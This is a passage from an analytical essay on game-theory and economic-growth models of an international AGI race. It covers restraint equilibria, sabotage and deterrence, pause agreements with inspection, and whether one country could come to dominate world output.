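[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With c at 5, the second bracket equals 3. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by more than 0.33, and if the chance is 50%, by more than 3. Holding back would therefore have to earn more than racing alone before AGI arrives, which is implausible unless haste leads to accidents or a public backlash.

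Restraint is much easier to sustain when countries can react to each other. Under a strategy known as grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. Rearranged, the condition for restraint is

c + [p / (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

Without interim returns, this becomes c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the right side is 0.8, compared with 8 in the single-round game, so a shared cost of 5 is more than enough to deter cheating. The threshold is lower because a country that cheats gets its head start only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, and after the response it faces a dangerous race.

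Interim returns can undo this. The factor p / (1 − p) is the expected number of rounds before AGI arrives, 9 in this case, and it multiplies the difference between C and D. If a mutual race earns each country just half a point more per round than mutual restraint, restraint fails, even if a country racing alone earns no more per round than it would in a mutual race. Abraham and colleagues show that restraint can last if AGI is distant and C is larger than D. They don't estimate C or D, and D could well be larger because faster progress brings better products to sell.

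The temptation to cheat also grows as AGI gets closer. In the example without interim returns, restraint fails once the chance of AGI exceeds 62.5% per round, and governments that expect this have a reason to cheat earlier. The RAND model assumes a constant chance, so it leaves out this problem.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, do let the danger change over time. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances at its own constant speed, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Unlike in the RAND model, faster progress by both firms raises both firms' profits.

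Two equal firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the effective yearly risk of disaster in a race exceeds the extra growth in profits from racing. If profits would grow 10% a year in a race and 5% at the safe pace, the break-even risk is 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing and pacing when firms respond only to the current state of the race. They find that only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both are in a middle range, and only pacing is at high risk. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

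In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines one way to slow development, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, and inspectors would track AI chips and check their use. People would keep access to current AI applications.

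### Unequal countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence in which one country starts ahead, unlike in the RAND model. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses has none. A country that pauses can still win, so "pausing" here means developing more slowly and carefully.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard will pause too when the cost of a catastrophe is at least

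(W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose the same pace, and σ measures technological uncertainty. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this formula and three similar ones give the following outcomes, depending on the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win:

| Frontrunner's chance at equal pace | Both race | Racing and pausing both stable | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
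|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A moderate lead makes a mutual pause harder to reach, because the laggard has more to gain from hurrying. With a large lead, the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races. A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes a mutual pause easier to reach, as a higher B does in the RAND model. Between equal countries, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of 1.6 when W is 1, but at 0.8 when W is 0.7.

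The table also shows that if a catastrophe would be bad enough, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. The RAND model rules this out because it assumes that one racing country creates all the danger, so pausing while the rival races does not reduce it. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that only the winner's level of caution matters, so a country that pauses reduces the danger even while its rival races.

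Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Suppose c is 10 with one racer and 20 with two. A country whose rival races then gets 62 by holding back and 60 by racing, so it holds back. Mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium. The result therefore depends heavily on whether two reckless programmes are much more dangerous than one, and neither group has evidence about this.

### Differing beliefs

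The RAND model also assumes that both governments agree about the danger. If they disagree, one government with little fear of AGI is enough to start a race. For example, if one believes that c is 10 and the other believes it is 5, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first will then race too, although it would have preferred to hold back.

A country's belief in its own competence has a similar effect. If it thinks its AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability π_rival, its motive to go first grows by D × (π_self − π_rival), where D is the loss from a disaster. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If D is 1,000 and the country puts the two probabilities at 95% and 90%, the premium is 50. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore strengthens the motive to race. Both countries may believe that their own AGI would be safer, though at most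 one can be right.

### When second place is better

Abraham and colleagues also mention that the second country might do better than the first, for instance by learning from the leader's efforts. If B is 100 and A is 60, accelerating lowers a country's expected payoff by 8 points even before the shared cost, and both hold back. (The paper's appendix lists a second-mover advantage as one way to get a game of chicken, in which each country wants to do the opposite of the other. Its own payoff table allows this only if c is negative.)

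In the model, AGI still arrives, because one country always develops it. In reality, if AGI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, each country might wait for the other to pay. A very generous transfer could cause the same problem, because in Tan's model a country that must give away half the value has no competitive reason to spend I on going first.

A second-mover advantage is most plausible if the gains come mainly from using AI widely. Abraham and colleagues note that China may be concentrating on adoption and the United States on the most advanced models. A and B in their model combine the gains from development and adoption, so we cannot use it to determine which strategy yields larger gains.

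### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma at all?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, argues that the usual description is wrong. In its model, countries can agree not to build superintelligence at all, and then both get 0. If they build it, the winner gains W, the loser loses the same amount, and with probability q the winner loses control and both suffer a disaster worth −D. Breaking the agreement pays only if (1 − q)W is larger than qD, or

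q < W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% risk of disaster. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

Abraham and colleagues reach the same two cases, so the dispute is mostly about the numbers. But restraint differs between the two models. Countries that hold back in the RAND game still get AGI, only more safely, while in the essay they give up AGI and any growth it would bring.

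This matters if AGI benefits the loser too. In an example with the earlier payoffs of 100 and 60, D is 900 and restraint again means no AGI and a payoff of 0. If the risk is below 8.2%, both countries prefer a mutual race to no AGI, so they have no dilemma. The essay calls this case a deadlock. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only in the narrow range between 8.2% and 10%, and above 10% it is a coordination game.

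Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger grows with the prize. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it would also raise the risk of war and of losing control. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent. If the shared cost c were instead a fixed fraction of the gap A − B, the size of the prize would not affect the result of their test. With x at 0.3, restraint would be stable whenever c exceeded a fifth of the gap, whether the gap was 40 or 40,000.

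Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins. Once the rival is already racing, a country that waits suffers the same disaster if the rival's AGI fails, so the size of the disaster no longer affects its decision. The right-hand column of the RAND payoff table gives the same result. Tan therefore expects that even a serious AI accident would not stop a race under way, because the prize for winning would remain.

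## Races with sabotage or a single winner

A state in a race can also try to slow its rival down. In the opening game of Root's June 2026 paper for RAND, economic growth is highest when the United States and China cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other's AI programmes. RAND's summary of the paper gives no growth figures, so it does not show how much output the two countries would lose.

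### What sabotage costs

Sabotage produces nothing, so a government has reason to use it only if it gains from its rival's loss. Suppose both economies grow 6% a year without sabotage, and sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 percentage point and its rival's by 3. The first number in each cell is Country 1's growth, and the second is Country 2's.

| | Country 2 cooperates | Country 2 sabotages |
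|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cooperates** | 6%, 6% | 3%, 5% |
| **Country 1 sabotages** | 5%, 3% | 2%, 2% |

A government that cares only about its own growth never sabotages, because sabotage always lowers that growth by one percentage point. But suppose each government values a point of lead over its rival as much as a point of its own growth. If its rival cooperates, sabotaging scores 5 + 2 = 7 and cooperating scores 6. If its rival sabotages, sabotaging scores 2 and cooperating scores 3 − 2 = 1. Both therefore sabotage, and both grow 2% a year. After 20 years neither has a lead, and each economy is 1.5 times its original size instead of the 3.2 times it would have reached if both had cooperated.

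The loss also depends on whether the damage continues. If saboteurs destroyed 5% of the machines every year in Latham-Proença's fully automated economy, growth would fall from 18% to 13%, and output after 20 years would be 58% lower than without sabotage. A single strike that destroyed half of all machines would halve output, but growth would then resume at 18%, and output would recover to its old level in about four years.

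### Weapons, repetition and pre-emption

Root adds features to the game one at a time, and the first three all make rivalry worse. The first is "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, which would upset the military balance. In the example above, such weapons would make a lead more valuable, and sabotage is worthwhile once a point of lead is worth more than half a point of growth.

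Root's second addition, repeated play, is more surprising because Abraham and colleagues found that countries can sustain restraint more easily when they can react to each other. RAND's summary does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that an advantage won today also helps a country later. The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed in 2000 that this can lead rivals to fight even when they understand each other perfectly. A country that fell behind might also lose the means to retaliate, which would remove the threat that sustains restraint.

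The third is the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if a rival's superintelligence could disable a state's nuclear deterrent, the state would have to act before the rival finished building it. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: the rival does not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can still win. The danger is smaller if AI improves gradually, since other states then have time to keep up.

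Finally, Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These could make cooperation attractive, but only to support nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of more hands. This aim is narrower than sharing technology and could leave other countries with less of the economic gain. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

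### When the winner takes everything

The race in Tan's model is close to winner-takes-all. Tan expects the follower's share of AGI's value, S, to be near zero, because the leader would dominate the follower economically and militarily. If V is that value, I the leader's investment, π the chance that AGI is safe and D each country's loss if it is not, the expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

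Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a country compares leading with following, and going first is better whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

D does not appear in this condition. It does matter to a country that compares deploying AGI with having no AGI at all, and it matters twice to a planner who counts both countries' losses. Suppose that I is 10, π is 90% and S is zero. The lowest values of V at which each would deploy are then:

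| | D = 200 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| A country racing a rival | 11 | 11 |
| A country with no rival | 33 | 56 |
| A planner for both countries | 56 | 100 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". If D is 200 and V is 20, the leader expects to lose 12 but deploys anyway, because it would lose 20 if its rival deployed first. A worse catastrophe widens this range without making either country more cautious. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* restates the model for any number of competitors. When the follower gets nothing, the region exists for any expected damage above zero.

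The argument depends on the rival deploying AGI no matter what. If neither country deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −12 or −20. Tan makes the same point about nuclear weapons. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter it from striking. If π now stands for the chance that a first strike succeeds, the numbers above would give that state a threshold of 33 instead of 11.

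In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, high risk rules out permanent racing, because a firm that pauses can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster. The two results conflict mainly because Tan looks at the last decision of a race, when waiting no longer affects what the rival does.

The assumption that the follower gets nothing is also doubtful. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. If the follower received 30% of the value, a racing country would deploy at 28 instead of 11. S divides the value of AGI between the countries and affects the expected size of the gain only indirectly, because a low S leads to earlier deployment, when developers have had less time to make AGI safe.

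Tan also proposes that a country deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if the system is unsafe. A deposit of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, would make the leader as cautious as the planner. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, though a smaller deposit would still help. In his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if AGI turns out to be unsafe, but in his text, the leader loses it for any deployment without a safety certificate. Under the rule in the text, a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example, instead of 400. Either version needs an authority that can hold a superpower's money.

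### Richer but less likely to survive

Tan's planner decides when AGI is worth deploying. In 2024 Jones modelled a planner who instead decides how long to keep using AI that brings both growth and a risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) adds a race to Jones's model.

Each year of AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People initially value a year of life at six years' worth of consumption, which is roughly the current US figure. This multiple rises by 0.1 with each year of AI use, because people have more to lose as they grow richer. Another year is worth the risk while a 10% gain in consumption outweighs a 1% risk to life, so the planner stops when the multiple reaches 10. This happens after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the chance that humanity has survived is 67%.

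In the race, the country that has used more AI wins, counting any head start. The loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's consumption. For a rough idea of b, Currie looks at Japan, whose income per person had reached 77% of the American level by 1980, and uses values of 0.2 to 0.3. The leader has to use so much AI that overtaking it is no longer worth the extra risk to the follower. With b at 0.3 and a head start worth 1.8 years, Currie gets these results:

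| | No AI | Planner | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of AI use | 0 | 40 | 139 |
| Consumption of the winner (start = 1) | 1 | 55 | about 1 million |
| Chance of survival | 100% | 67% | 25% |
| Expected welfare of the winner | 6.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

The race makes the surviving winner far richer, but its expected welfare is lower than if nobody had ever used AI.

Currie's formula understates the problem because it omits the extra consumption that the follower gets from the additional AI it must use to win. With that term included, the same payoffs give about 239 years of AI use and a 9% chance of survival. Currie also calculates that a head start of 3.6 years would let the leader stop at the planner's 40 years, but the corrected head start is about 29 years. A follower that overshoots the best level by only a few years loses very little, so a small head start does not deter it.

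Rivalry therefore lowers growth in Root's game, where countries damage each other's programmes, and raises it in Currie's, where they take more risk. A GDP forecast that assumes survival would make Currie's race look like a success. Greater danger shortens the race in Currie's model because the follower must add to the risk to win. It does not in Tan's model because the risk is the same whichever country leads.

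### An agreement that runs out

If both countries are better off holding back, they could agree to pause and inspect each other. Tan expects inspection to calm a race while AGI is still far off. But a country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a pause could last before cheating becomes too tempting.

Gan's follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower slows down. With constant research speeds, the time it needs to catch up is

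T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up, diffusion initially provides 81% of the follower's progress and catching up takes 12 months. A follower with the same lag that relied only on its own research would need just six. A leader can therefore pause for longer when its rival depends on copying.

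A leader that slows down instead of stopping can keep its lead by using as little as 0.86% of its computing power for research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the follower keeps racing, this only lowers Gan's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to about 72%, and most of the remaining danger comes from the follower. These estimates are based on an assumed 75% risk in an unrestrained programme, which Gan took from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project.

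A mutual pause reduces the risk much more, to 27% if it lasts 12 months and 7% if it lasts 24. Both figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI then removes the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

During the pause the gap between the countries stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster and catches up sooner. The other country then has less time to discover it and respond.

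Gan values a kept agreement at 2.5 for each country, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time available shrinks, it takes more intensive and more expensive monitoring to maintain that chance:

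| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months the agreement is worth less than the open race, and both countries would rather let it lapse. By comparison, *AI 2040* proposes a five-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this 18.9-month limit to at least 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would be 10.9 months. If both countries committed to doing the same amount of safety research, the limit would be 25.5 months, because the agreement would then be worth more to them.

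Rivals with more equal computing power have less time for an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

The payoffs are illustrative values that combine survival, control and cost, so they don't measure lost GDP. Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But the leader resumes work after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. The leader therefore loses its position by holding back only if the follower's temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm.

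The agreement also needs a credible threat to restart the race. With the payoffs above, the threat is credible because racing is worth 1.0, while waiting as the other country advances is worth only 0.6. But when Gan replaces the game's risks with the scenario's, racing at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

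### Would a state carry out the threat?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance. If the threat worked, no state would have to carry it out, and the economic cost would come from slower AI development rather than from damage. In Root's equilibrium, by contrast, both countries commit sabotage.

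In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr argues that such threats are not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single step would give one country complete control.

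If Mazarr is right, much of the predicted loss of growth may never occur. In the earlier example, sabotage is worthwhile only if it cuts the rival's growth by more than 2 percentage points. If it cut growth by only half a point, the saboteur would grow 5% and its rival 5.5%. The saboteur would fall behind, so neither country would sabotage the other, and both would grow 6%.

However, Mazarr's objection applies mainly to large attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider covert operations that spoil the training of an AI model, which require neither hundreds of targets nor a war. If these operations take few resources, they could still be worthwhile. A government that overestimates what sabotage can achieve may also try it. And without a credible threat of sabotage, the two countries lose one restraint on racing and are left in the kind of race that Abraham and colleagues describe.

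Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while they keep investing in AI and make their data centres harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and duplicating them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Such protection uses up output even if no attack ever comes. In the fully automated economy, diverting 5% of output from investment to protection would lower growth by 2.5 percentage points a year, half as much as losing 5% of all machines to sabotage every year.

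## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In the race models, the winner's prize is a fixed number. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson considers how large that prize could become. He concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, could probably end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone, but only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology from spreading. His conclusions are tentative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

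### When the larger economy grows faster

Growth today is roughly exponential, so a country's growth rate depends little on its size. American output is about eight times British output, and if both economies grow at the same rate, the ratio will be the same in a century.

AGI could change this because a country could turn output into labour by buying chips and robots. In Latham-Proença's fully automated economy, this makes growth fast but steady. Davidson expects technology to improve as well, which would make growth superexponential, and illustrates the result with a formula:

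Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years, and k is a constant for the strength of the feedback. The economy grows at a rate of k × Y, where Y is its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose a leader starts with an output of 2, a follower starts with 1, k is 0.02, and the two neither trade nor copy each other. At first the leader grows 4% a year and the follower 2%. After 15 years the leader produces 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5 and the follower 1 / (1 − 0.3) = 1.43. By then the leader is growing 10% a year and the follower just under 3%. The last column of the table gives the output of a single economy that starts with 3.

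| Year | Leader alone | Follower alone | Leader's share | One joint economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.11 | 69% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% | 7.5 |
| 15 | 5 | 1.43 | 78% | 30 |

The formula is so simplified that it gives the leader infinite output after 25 years, which is impossible. It also makes growth depend on size alone, so a large country with poor technology would grow faster than a small one with the best. The value of k used here was chosen to give round numbers, and nobody has measured the real one. Whether growth would accelerate at all depends on how strong the feedback is, which RAND's model of a leader and a follower covers in more detail.

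Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth and concludes that it is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Regulation and physical bottlenecks are among the main unknowns.

A lead can also be expressed in years. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow 3% a year, the smaller one is 14 years behind. Davidson assumes that both then pass through the same stages of growth, still 14 years apart. The size of the lead then depends on how much an economy grows in 14 years:

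| Growth rate that both economies reach | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4.6% a year (the median in Sytsma's Agent World) | 1.9 | 65% |
| 18% a year (Korinek and Suh's full automation) | 10 | 91% |
| Doubling every two years | 128 | 99% |

One country would therefore dominate only if growth became much faster than in most of the estimates described earlier. Davidson thinks growth could become that fast, because factories and robots might eventually double in number within weeks.

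### Growing together or apart

If the leader and the follower trade so freely that they work as one economy, they start with a joint output of 3. After 15 years they produce 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, compared with a total of 6.43 if they grow separately. If they split the 30 in proportion to their starting sizes, the leader gets 20 instead of 5, and the follower gets 10 instead of 1.43.

Both countries are far richer if they trade, but the leader's share of their combined output then stays at 67% instead of rising to 78%. A leader should trade if it wants the largest absolute gain, but not if it cares only about its relative gain. Without trade, its output is three quarters lower, and the follower loses an even larger fraction.

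The conflict depends on how they split the output. If the leader insisted on 80%, it would get 24 and the follower 6. Each would have over four times what it could produce alone, and the leader's share of total output would be slightly higher than if they had separated. In this example, the follower is better off trading as long as the leader takes less than 95%. Davidson accepts that a leader in a strong position could in theory get such terms. In practice, it would struggle to stop the follower from learning through trade, which would undermine its lead and therefore its bargaining position.

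The example also exaggerates how much trade adds, because real countries already trade, and combining two economies does not let every researcher and factory in one benefit from all those in the other. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it leads to the first of four objections that Davidson considers.

### More than half of the world

If trade lets countries grow as one economy, a leader has to outgrow all the others combined. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so in the toy formula it starts with an output of 1 and the rest of the world starts with 3. If the other countries trade among themselves but not with the United States, the formula gives them an output of 30 after 15 years and gives the United States 1.43. The US share of world output falls from 25% to under 5%.

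A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest by cutting them off. Davidson doubts that a country with 25% could gain a majority through bargaining, because refusing to trade would hurt it more than the rest of the world. A natural bargain would keep each country's share of world output constant. A century of trade has not given the United States a majority.

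An early lead in AI, however, might let one country outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. The United States' share is 25% and cannot rise eightfold, so he multiplies American output by eight and leaves the rest of the world's unchanged. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's then goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States about 70% of the total. The same calculation takes China from 20% to two thirds.

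The choice of dates has a large effect on this result. The economist Angus Maddison's tables in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) put Britain's share at 1.1% in 1500, but it had already reached 2.9% by 1700, before the age of steam and factories. It was 5.2% in 1820 and peaked, among the years in the tables, at 9.0% in 1870. Repeating Davidson's calculation with later starting dates gives much lower figures:

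| Period | Rise in Britain's share | Implied US share |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1870 | 7.9 times | 73% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 3.1 times | 51% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.7 times | 37% |

The period from 1700 fits the industrial revolution best, and over that period the United States is at the threshold. The estimates before 1820 also involve more conjecture, as Maddison warns.

Population growth explains about half of Britain's rise since 1500. Its share of world population rose from 0.9% to 2.5%, while its income per person rose from 1.3 to 3.6 times the world average. This need not weaken the analogy, because AI agents could add to a country's workforce much as extra people did. A more serious problem is that Britain started with a very small share of world output, and a small share is easier to multiply. No country had more than about a third of world output in any of the years in Maddison's tables.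 China had 33% in 1820, and the United States had 27% in 1950.

Britain's lead also came slowly and did not last. Broadberry estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that British income per person grew only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Other countries had begun to copy British industry by the late 19th century, and by the early 20th century the United States had a higher income per person than Britain.

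The White House Council of Economic Advisers makes the same comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), where it asks whether AI could separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. But the paper doesn't analyze AGI, so it gives no independent support for a figure like 70%.

A group of allies would not need such a dramatic rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce 50.5% of world output. They would lose that majority if Australia, the smallest of them, stayed out.

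### Foreign suppliers

Even a country with more than half of world output depends on others for essential goods. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build its own.

Davidson replies that a leading country could withstand the loss. If the United States had 60% of world output and cut off trade, and output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the United States would still have 60% and could go on to outgrow the rest of the world. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell, or threaten to withdraw to get a better trade deal.

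The reply assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. If American output fell to a third of its earlier level but output elsewhere fell only to two thirds, the United States would produce 20 units and the others 27, so it would lose its majority. A leader that relies on foreign chip-making equipment might well suffer more than its suppliers.

Davidson also argues that the loss would be brief, because an economy that doubles every week could make it up within weeks. In the toy formula, recovering from a fall to one third takes almost three times as long as output took to double just before the break. That is three weeks if output doubled every week, but 20 years if it grew 10% a year. The loss is therefore brief only if the country separates after growth has become extremely fast. Before that, a government would have to accept years of lower output in exchange for a larger share later.

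### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries, the most convincing objection to one country outgrowing the rest. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan, South Korea and later China grew faster than the United States. AI spreads through copying too. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the published results made similar systems much easier to build. Companies can also train models on answers from a rival's model, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

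The leading country would find it hard to stop other countries from learning from its technology, because its own firms profit from selling it. If an American company sells a robot to a German one, the price covers the robot but not everything that German engineers learn from it. The sale makes both companies richer and raises American GDP, but it lowers America's future share of world output. To protect that share, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales or charge foreign buyers for what their countries would learn.

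Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to fellow democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to keep AGI from authoritarian countries, or that a Chinese-led bloc would do the same to them. A small group that seized power in a coup might also try, using obedient AI systems to control the economy.

Britain tried to keep its technology from spreading during its industrial revolution. According to *A History of Western Society*, skilled mechanics could not legally leave the country until 1825, and firms could not export textile machinery until 1843. Many workers left anyway. William Cockerill, a carpenter from Lancashire, began building cotton-spinning equipment in Belgium with his sons in 1799. Jeremy (1977) studied the British records in *Damming the Flood* and found that the bans became increasingly contradictory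 and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Davidson about how much followers would gain from diffusion. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) supposes that AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. He argues that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because they still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. If progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution, which Kokotajlo believes would have been enough for one great power to take over the world.

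He knows that Britain failed to keep its secrets, but thinks that a whole economy reveals far more of them than a single AI project would. Investors or a government could fund a project for years without it selling anything that others could copy. This argument is stronger for AI research than for robots and other goods, which a country has to use widely to grow.

The disagreement depends largely on whether copying speeds up as much as invention. Suppose output doubles every 20 years and a follower country is five years behind the leader. The leader's output is 1.2 times the follower's. If growth speeds up tenfold, so that output doubles every two years, and the follower is still five years behind, the leader's output is 5.7 times as large. But if copying also speeds up tenfold, the delay shrinks to six months and the leader's output is again 1.2 times the follower's.

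Followers with capable AI could probably copy much faster than human engineers can. Davidson expects them to have such AI, because American companies would compete to sell it abroad. Kokotajlo's case is strongest if the leader keeps its best systems to itself. Followers would then get little of the gain unless the leader deliberately shared its work, as *AI 2040* proposes through open research.

### Who earns the surplus from exported AI

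Companies in the leading country have a strong reason to sell AI abroad, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. Davidson describes German workers following instructions from American AI systems to build robots with the machines they already have. For this reason, he expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States. The robots would then build more robots in the same countries, so production would remain spread around the world.

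How Germany and the United States divide the gain depends on how many companies sell the AI. Suppose a German factory adds €10 million of value a year without AI and €30 million with it, before paying for the AI. Running the AI costs the seller €2 million a year, so the surplus is €18 million. If only one company sells such AI, it can charge almost €20 million, and the factory will still be slightly better off buying. If several companies sell equally good AI, they will undercut each other until the price is close to €2 million.

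A weaker competitor helps the factory too. Suppose a Chinese company's AI would raise the factory's value to only €25 million, at the same running cost. The Chinese company could cut its price to €2 million, leaving the factory with €23 million. The American company must then leave the factory at least as much, so it can charge at most €7 million.

| Sellers of AI | Highest price, € million | Left for the factory, € million | American profit, € million |
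|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | almost 20 | just over 10 | almost 18 |
| One American company and a weaker Chinese one | 7 | 23 | 5 |
| Several equal American companies | about 2 | about 28 | about 0 |

World output rises by the same amount in all three cases. Rivalry between American and Chinese sellers thus benefits the countries that buy from them, and those countries would lose that benefit if the sellers cooperated by agreeing to share the market.

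The gain may not appear in German GDP, even though the factory is in Germany. If a single seller runs the AI in Texas, the factory adds hardly more to German GDP than before, because GDP excludes the cost of the imported service.

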